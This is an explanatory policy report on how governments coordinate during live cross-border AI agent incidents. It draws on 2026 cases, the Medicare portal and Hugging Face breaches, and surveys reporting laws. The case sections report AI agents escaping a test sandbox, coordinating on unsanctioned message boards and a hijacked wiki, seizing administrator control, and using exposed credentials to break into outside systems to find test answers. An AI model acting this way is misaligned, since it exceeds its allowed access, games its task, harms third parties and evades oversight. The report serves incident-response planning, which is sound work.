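# Coordinating National Authorities During a Live Cross-Border AI Incident

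## What is a live cross-border AI incident, and what has to be coordinated?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking many steps on its own, using tools, accounts and networks. It can write and run programs, log in to services and rent computing power. The servers it reaches may be anywhere, so a single agent can operate in several countries at once. If it starts causing damage, its developer, the companies whose machines it uses and the people it harms may be under different governments, each of which can normally give binding orders only on its own territory. This possibility became concrete in 2026, when about seven hundred agents deployed by OpenAI carried out a multi-day intrusion into a third party, according to Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026).

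Official definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must already have happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from AI hazards, which involve potential harm. Its list of harms, as reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, ranges from injury and rights violations to the disruption of critical infrastructure. The US standards agency NIST's cybersecurity guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), adopts a broader definition from US law, which covers whatever "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a computer system or the information in it. The broader definition is more useful during a live event, because authorities may need to act before harm has occurred or before anyone has discovered it.

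An incident is live while it is under way and decisions can still change how far it spreads. To judge whether it is cross-border, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask whether containment requires international coordination. Containment is any action that stops an incident spreading, such as shutting down a model, closing accounts, isolating servers or blocking traffic. By this test, an agent that attacks one hospital from servers in two other countries is more of a cross-border problem than a fault that harms users in thirty countries but that the developer can repair from its head office. The test can be hard to apply in the first hour, because nobody may know where the agent is running. Authorities then have to assume that containment requires international coordination.

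Every such case involves two kinds of authority. The home authority belongs to the country where the AI developer has its seat. An affected authority belongs to a country where the agent runs or does harm. The same country can be both the home country and an affected one.

Most public rules on AI incidents so far concern reporting. The Future Society, a policy organisation, observes that California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reporting, but that "reporting is not response". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries in the United States and finds that reporting systems aim either to learn from past events or to hold someone accountable for them. It leaves out emergencies and crises as a separate matter. A good report can arrive weeks late and still prevent the next accident.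 Responders have to change the course of the present one, so a rough message in the first hour about which accounts and servers are involved and what seems to stop it is more useful to them than a full explanation of causes later.

### Six tasks

Technical guides break incident response into steps. Nelson and colleagues list detecting, responding and recovering, while Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists detection, verification, response and recovery. These steps cover what must be done to the machines. When several governments are involved, someone must also warn the others and someone must lead. That makes six tasks: detect the incident, notify the other governments, judge severity, choose a lead, order containment, and declare the incident over.

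Detecting an incident includes recognising what kind of event it is. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through networks worldwide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. The week's delay was scripted, so it doesn't indicate how long attribution would take. But the disagreement was not scripted, and it suggests that governments that see the same damage and guess at different causes could respond in incompatible ways.

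Notification means telling an authority about a known or suspected incident. It requires a contact point, which is a named office that sends and receives incident warnings for a government and can be reached at all hours. Whether anyone is legally required to send a warning is a separate question from whether someone is available to receive it.

The judged severity of an incident determines how much attention the warning gets. Escalation moves an incident to a higher level of decision, for example from technical staff to ministers or from one country to several. A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that sets off notification, escalation or containment. Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of eight criteria that sorts incidents into three outcomes: escalate, alert other countries, or discard. Some events go directly to the highest level before anyone has confirmed harm, including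 the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained system) and the developer's loss of control. Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for acting so early: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the danger and its results. They tried the criteria on ten cases and found that they worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was identifiable. That is encouraging for live incidents, but the test used documented cases and involved no time pressure. Governments have not agreed on any such criteria. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should set off an emergency response.

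The lead authority maintains a single account of the incident, deals with the companies and sets priorities. Within one country, the question is which agency is responsible. Across borders, no national authority can command another, so there is a lead only if the other authorities accept it.

A containment order is a legally binding instruction from a public authority to carry out containment. Companies will often act without one. The order matters when a company refuses, or hesitates because shutting down a service would hurt paying customers.

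Declaring the incident over carries its own risk. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise conditions return to what they were at the start. An agent that is contained but not removed might leave dormant copies behind. The danger is greater across borders because a country that reopens its networks early can let the agent back into its neighbours' networks.

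These tasks depend on one another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) rates 13 government capabilities against a set of imagined AI crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, it rates as many as 12 of them as indispensable, meaning that a gap in any one would make the whole response fail. The research team assigned the scores itself and rated each capability at most twice, so the number is only an illustration. But the reasoning is easy to check, since an office that could order containment won't do so if the warning never reaches it.

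### Who holds the pieces

The developer trains the model and usually runs it, so it can stop an agent most directly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says AI providers may have to revoke access to the model, isolate the servers that answer requests, return to an earlier safe version, or restrict what agents can do. A hosting provider, which rents out servers, storage and accounts, can close an account without understanding the agent that uses it. The victim is often the first to see the damage but may not know that an AI agent caused it.

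On the public side, an emergency response team (CSIRT or CERT) handles computer security incidents for a country, sector or organisation. AI regulators supervise the companies. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office does this for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models but usually has no power to give orders. Political leaders get involved when containing the incident would itself do serious harm, for instance by cutting off services that hospitals or banks rely on.

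Governments have the authority to respond to an incident, but developers and network operators hold much of the information they need. Somani and colleagues note that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Participants in RAND's exercise expected the US government to depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the agents' behaviour. A minister may therefore have the power to shut down a data centre but no way to find out which one needs to be shut down.

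### Three containment situations

How badly an incident hurts people is separate from how hard it is to stop. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) plots hypothetical losses of control on two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard the harm is to interrupt. It distinguishes events that are fairly easy to contain, those that are difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, and those that are permanent. The difficulty of coordination depends on where the agent runs and who can reach it there. Three situations cover most of the possibilities.

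(a) The developer can still switch the agent off. The agent sends each request to a model on the developer's own servers, so it stops when the developer stops answering. The developer matters most in this case, followed by the home authority, which can reach the developer most directly and has the best chance of imposing a binding order. Affected authorities need little more than a way to send either of them a credible warning. Switching the agent off may still leave behind stolen passwords or programs that it installed elsewhere.

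(b) The agent works through accounts and servers at several hosting providers. Mengesha and colleagues describe a version of this in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and the government has to work out who would detect it, which agency is responsible and what legal powers could be used to stop it. The developer's switch would not stop such a copy. The hosting providers matter most, and when they act matters as much as whether they are willing to, because an agent that loses one account can carry on from another. If the providers are in three countries, three affected authorities may have to act at nearly the same time.

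(c) Copies run on machines that nobody has located. No company can close an account, because the machines belong to people and organisations who do not know that they are hosts. Emergency response teams, working with network operators, matter most here because they routinely find infected machines and tell the owners. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the capabilities for it. The remaining tools, such as blocking whole classes of traffic, are blunt, and political leaders have to decide whether to use them.

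An incident can move from (a) to (c) while officials are still discussing it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

### What "within hours" means

Two events from ordinary computing supply measured times. Neither involved an AI agent.

Slammer was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch had been available for about six months. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.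 About 43 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States and 12 per cent in South Korea, with the rest in other countries, including China and the Netherlands. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but it clogged networks, causing airlines to cancel flights and cash machines to fail.

Within an hour, staff at many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that little else needed. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), this reduced congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work at such speeds.

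The time available for coordination depends heavily on the doubling time. If growth stays exponential, one infected machine becomes N machines after T × log₂ N, where T is the doubling time. Reaching 75,000 machines takes a little over 16 doublings, which is under two and a half minutes at 8.5 seconds each (the real worm slowed down as it overloaded the networks that carried it). Code Red, a worm of 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes, so the same growth would take ten hours. Telephone calls between capitals are useless in the first case but could help a great deal in the second, where a three-hour delay would multiply the number of infected machines almost thirtyfold.

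Slammer is closest to situation (c), but it is a poor guide to how fast an AI agent would spread. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. A capable model takes up many gigabytes and needs powerful hardware, which should make full copies far slower to spread, though a small program that calls a model running elsewhere could travel much faster. Slammer was also easier to counter because it behaved identically everywhere and could not change its method when defenders put up a filter, as an agent might. The heavy traffic it generated made it easy to notice. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that fell silent after ten minutes could have taken hours or days to identify.

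The second case began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that connected after that were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. It disrupted air travel, health care and finance around the world.

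No government had a part in stopping it. According to *CROWDSTRIKE OUTAGE* (Bunch, Ton and Lock), the outage began in Australia at about 3.30 pm, which in eastern Australian time is 05:30 UTC. CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the update at 05:27 UTC. The Australian federal government held its coordination meeting that night, and CrowdStrike attended. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) briefed more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, passed on repair instructions and studied whether attackers might exploit the outage. Repair took much longer than withdrawing the update. It took ten days to bring about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors back online, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

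The CrowdStrike outage is a nearly ideal example of situation (a). One company had caused the fault, knew what it had sent out, could withdraw it from a single place and had strong reasons to act quickly. Even so, 78 minutes were enough for worldwide disruption. The developer of an AI agent, by contrast, might not know that the agent is misbehaving, or might first hear of it from a victim abroad whose message it has no reason to trust. An agent can also open new accounts while its developer is still investigating, whereas a faulty update stays on the machines that received it. Once the agent does this, the incident is in situation (b), for which neither Slammer nor CrowdStrike provides a measured time.

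## How did governments find out about the AI agent breaches of 2026?

In the two best-documented AI agent breaches of 2026, governments learned of the break-ins from the companies involved, and only after they were over. Both breaches began with OpenAI models in internal training or testing. In June, one model got into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, a large group of models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The published dates show where each warning was delayed.

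### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services released through parliament on 23 November. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics site. Between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, it found a way in and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some accounts, including the Prime Minister's, date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California and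 in UTC.

The timeline contains no action by any Australian agency before September. OpenAI found the breach itself, and only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to search through billions of training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. The company told the Australian government 29 days later.

OpenAI has since said that it delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a news site that tracks such incidents. It now says that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for both the breach and the handling of it, and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary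 committee on 6 October. A warning should not wait for a complete account, because OpenAI could not have known in August whether anyone else had found the same hole in the Medicare site.

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, but Marles says Altman did not mention the matter.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September to report a "security vulnerability" and offer a briefing and supporting evidence. It wrote to an inbox for public tips about security flaws, which staff checked once a day, although the agency has a round-the-clock cyber security operations centre. Staff opened the email at 2.12 pm on Friday. The security team began checking whether the flaw was real on Monday 14 September and confirmed it on Tuesday.

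Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate that same Tuesday. The Directorate is the intelligence agency that handles much of the country's technical cyber defence. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, around 19 September. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for further details until 22 September. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an investigation at a press conference during the United Nations General Assembly, according to White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

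| Stage | Dates (2026) | Time taken | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI, had it noticed |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
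| Confirmation to Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials | 15 to about 19 September | about 4 days | Services Australia and the Signals Directorate |

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the government after 83 days, and the information reached the office nine days later. The company therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the delay, though for most of that time it did not know what its model had done. OpenAI held the information for at least 29 days before sending the email, compared with nine days for the government. The tabled documents establish only that OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August, so someone there may have spotted it earlier.

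The government's nine-day delay deserves as much attention as the company's 83-day one, because it would remain even if developers reported at once. The email went unread for 35.5 hours, about 27 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty update in 2024. The slow warning also gave human attackers more time to find the flaw. Services Australia had repairs under way by 14 September, 87 days after the agent found it.

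### Why the warning climbed so slowly

The email gave officials little reason to hurry. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials (passwords and similar keys), deleted data or kept a way back in. OpenAI later changed part of this account, saying in a statement on 28 September that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of that statement. The list of affected sites also grew. The email concerned the Medicare service, while the September statement listed four Australian bodies, two of them belonging to the states of New South Wales and Victoria. By 10 October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Activity varied widely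 between sites. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to get around access controls but failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

A duty officer who read the first email would have seen a flaw in one website that held aggregate statistics. That is a minor incident by the usual measures of harm, and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But an AI agent had broken in without anyone telling it to, and the criteria of Gomez and colleagues place such a loss of control directly at the highest level. Services Australia first checked whether the flaw existed, as a security team does with any tip, and later considered what kind of event it was dealing with.

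The government's own inquiry reached a similar view. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it, together with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It also finds that the government's incident procedures are well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity but not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early across government. The review recommends stronger information sharing between technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The dates support this recommendation, since the Signals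 Directorate learned of the incident about four days before the coordinator did.

The government was reviewing its own conduct, partly through the agencies concerned, so the review's criticism of OpenAI carries less weight than its criticism of the government. The remit was also mainly domestic. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, list five subjects: reporting requirements, the government's internal arrangements, the duties of AI firms, the adequacy of the law, and the protection of government networks. None mentions how Australia should work with other governments during an incident, although the document places the review in the context of talks on common international reporting standards.

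The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The third is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents (see also Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Others concern criminal law, including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Ministers also announced a dedicated regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

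If developers had to report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it, OpenAI's email would have reached Canberra around 13 August, four weeks sooner than it did but still 55 days after the agent got in. (Whether any existing law required OpenAI to report is a separate question.) Such a deadline would not shorten the time before discovery, which was the longest stage in this case. To shorten that, developers have to monitor their agents in real time. OpenAI says that it has since expanded its monitoring and tightened network restrictions.

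The review also advises Australia to encourage AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country, "to maximise leverage" over them. An affected authority would need such a policy less if it could already compel a foreign developer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July case moved much faster, and this time the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report says that from 8 July agents exploited a flaw in an internal software service and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test. They found login credentials exposed online, and between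 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face puts the start at almost the same time. Its timeline, quoted in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, the evening of 8 July in California.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another on the internal service and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' traffic knocked out the service on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and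 a day later agents were on the internet again. Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The failure resembles the one in Canberra two months later. In both places technical staff knew the important fact but treated it as a fault to be fixed. OpenAI's report says that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize at the time the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The company did send one warning to an outsider before the attack. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. This was good security practice and, like the Medicare email, followed the established custom of reporting a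 flaw to whoever can fix it. The custom works well for fixing flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone hears about an agent that might find another one, as these agents did within two days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week. By the time it published the disclosure, the company had worked out that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, and had used its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. OpenAI's (2026) public statement of 21 July credits Hugging Face's staff and their AI agents with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

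OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, how OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible and took its first containment measures. It told the public the next day.

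OpenAI noticed the agents' escape after 11 days, warned Hugging Face a day later and told the public the day after that. Three weeks later it recorded another breach, and it took 29 days to warn Services Australia about it, even though it had just seen how useful quickly sharing information could be. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was asking about a breach. If so, OpenAI's speed in July is a poor guide to how fast a developer would warn a victim that has noticed nothing.

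The four days from 16 to 20 July matter most for planning a government response. The agents were running on OpenAI's own machines, so this looked like situation (a), in which the developer can switch the agent off, but OpenAI did not know there was anything to switch off. Hugging Face knew it had fought off AI agents and could shut them out of its own systems, but it had no control over the machines they came from. A government ready to issue a containment order on 17 July would not have known which company to send it to.

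The break-in also partly fit situation (b). OpenAI said in its 28 July update that its models had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. The company notified the owners of these services directly. Closing the relay alone might not have achieved much, since the agents also used public web tools that required no stolen account.

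### Which authorities became involved?

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, which names neither the agency nor the country. OpenAI's statement of 21 July, updated on 28 and 29 July, lists Hugging Face, the software vendor, the owners of other services, outside advisers and OpenAI's own safety committee as parties the company was working with or had informed, but it lists no government. Both companies are based in the United States, so the home authority and the main affected authority may well have been the same, and the case put little strain on relations between countries. For governments elsewhere, the first public warning was Hugging Face's post of 16 July, and the first to name a developer came five days later.

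The independent investigation contains little about who warned whom. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor, focuses on how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack over several days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period ends six days before OpenAI noticed anything. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of OpenAI's own inquiry, but OpenAI is still the main source for when it detected the activity and warned others.

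The Los Angeles Times reported that California, OpenAI's home state, sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A lawsuit can make other developers more careful, and this one may bring out internal records that would settle some of the dates above. It seeks to assign responsibility for the July incident but did not affect how the incident ended.

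Other developers disclosed cases in the weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September. UK government testers reported a further case involving Claude, so companies were not the only source. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face case led developers to search their records, as OpenAI says it did. Anthropic also relied on a review of its own transcripts when it told the Australian committee in October that its models had not entered government systems without authorisation.

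### What the breaches could not test

No government had to stop an agent in either of the two main cases. Hugging Face expelled the agents from its systems and OpenAI contained them at the source. The Medicare agent had finished with the portal almost three months before Services Australia opened the email. The cases therefore provide evidence about detection, notification and how officials judge severity, but not about how governments would agree on a lead, whether a containment order from one country would work on a company in another, or who would declare the incident over.

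In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote directly to the affected agency, without going through any American authority, and the agency took 12 days to reply with questions. The tabled messages show that Australian staff meanwhile worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready to. In a live incident, that first exchange would have to happen within the hour, and officials would need to ask whether the agent was still running, where else it had been and who at the company could shut it down.

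These cases probably also make the problem look easier than it is. OpenAI's agents were pursuing narrow tasks, a spending figure in one case and the answers to a test in the other, and the company could reconstruct what they had done from its records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for global defences against AI threats. Such defences would also have to cope with agents whose developers keep poor records or do not reply when contacted.

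## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how fast?

No law clearly required OpenAI to warn Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Australia had no reporting duty aimed at AI developers, and California's law, which does bind OpenAI, mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people. Elsewhere, several laws could apply to an AI agent incident, with deadlines from one hour to 15 days. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Three American states have since passed their own.

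The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. It includes cybersecurity laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 (enforceable since August 2026) |
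| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers that sign it | AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, up to 15 for other harm | As Article 55 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authority of the country where the incident happened, or the AI Office | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | In practice, December 2027 |
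| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential and important services | Emergency response team or national authority | Significant cyber incidents | 24-hour early warning, 72-hour notification | October 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Emergency response team and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Actively exploited flaws, severe incidents | 24-hour early warning, 72-hour notification | 11 September 2026 |
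| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public safety authority | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | State authorities | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| China's cyber incident measures | Operators of critical infrastructure | Sector and public security authorities | Major cyber incidents | 1 hour | November 2025 |
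| Australia's planned duty | AI companies | To be decided | Misaligned behaviour, cyber incidents caused by agents | To be decided | Not yet law |

### The European duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. It sets no reporting deadline in days, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

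The deadlines in days come from the safety chapter of a voluntary code, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts and OpenAI has signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, signatories must follow their first report with an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Four-week intervals suit an investigation, but authorities would need updates every few hours during a live incident.

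Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. It lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The national authority then has seven days to take measures, so even with the two-day deadline, official action could come nine days after the provider noticed the incident.

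The duty to report incidents under Article 73 has little effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change of dates does not mention Article 73, so the duty formally began on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so probably nobody has to report until those rules apply.

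The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, sets much shorter deadlines. It requires organisations such as hospitals, banks, energy companies and cloud providers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The directive also covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption. (The Commission has proposed amendments to NIS2, but they were not yet law in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.) If an AI agent attacked a European hospital, the hospital would normally have to report days before the agent's developer did, but it might describe the attack as an ordinary intrusion.

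The Cyber Resilience Act adds a similar duty for manufacturers, starting on 11 September 2026 according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It could apply to the makers of software that an agent breaks into. But the law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, and it is unclear whether an agent looking for the answers to a test is one.

### American states and federal advice

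*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. The reporting duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but the shorter period will matter less than it seems because both states use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident as California.

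In October 2026, the US federal agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on rogue AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that it lists ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The guidance is useful because it makes reporting part of the response. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer that reports nothing breaks no federal rule. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others signed a White House accord that Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to controls and audits.

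China has the shortest deadline in the table. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* explains that an operator of critical infrastructure must report a major incident within an hour, and that the authority then has at most 30 minutes to pass the most serious cases to the national level. This is the only rule in the table that sets a deadline in minutes for the government as well as one for the company. A similar limit could have sped up Canberra's handling of the Medicare email. China's rules for generative AI also require providers to report to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute describes that duty as covering unlawful content and misuse by users, not agents that escape control.

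### When does the clock start?

Reporting deadlines start at different points. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under Article 73, it runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider must report immediately once it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The EU code also counts from awareness, but includes cases in which a model "is reasonably suspected" of having caused the harm, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. Under the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, the deadline runs from when a developer learns of an incident or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

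A "reasonable belief" standard prevents a company from waiting for proof, but someone at the company still has to look at the evidence and connect it to an incident. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline would have produced a report on day 55, a 72-hour deadline on day 57, and a 15-day deadline on day 69. The strictest deadline would have produced a report two weeks earlier than the loosest, while noticing the breach within a week would have saved almost seven weeks.

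In the Hugging Face case, the reporting deadline depends on what the company must be aware of before the time limit begins. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own models were probably responsible, so the code's five-day limit would have ended on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended. But OpenAI's staff had discovered on 4 July that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. If the law had required OpenAI to report that loss of control within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet again and four days before they compromised Hugging Face's production systems. No law required this, because nobody outside the company had yet suffered harm. An authority might not have understood such a report or acted on it in time, but only a duty that covers near misses could have produced an official warning before the attack.

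Outsiders' discoveries can also trigger a reporting deadline. The Next Web describes a separate case, found by independent researchers, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Signatories to the EU code commit to watching media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and to giving users and third parties a clear way to report it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and the AI Office has had a confidential channel for whistleblowers since November 2025.

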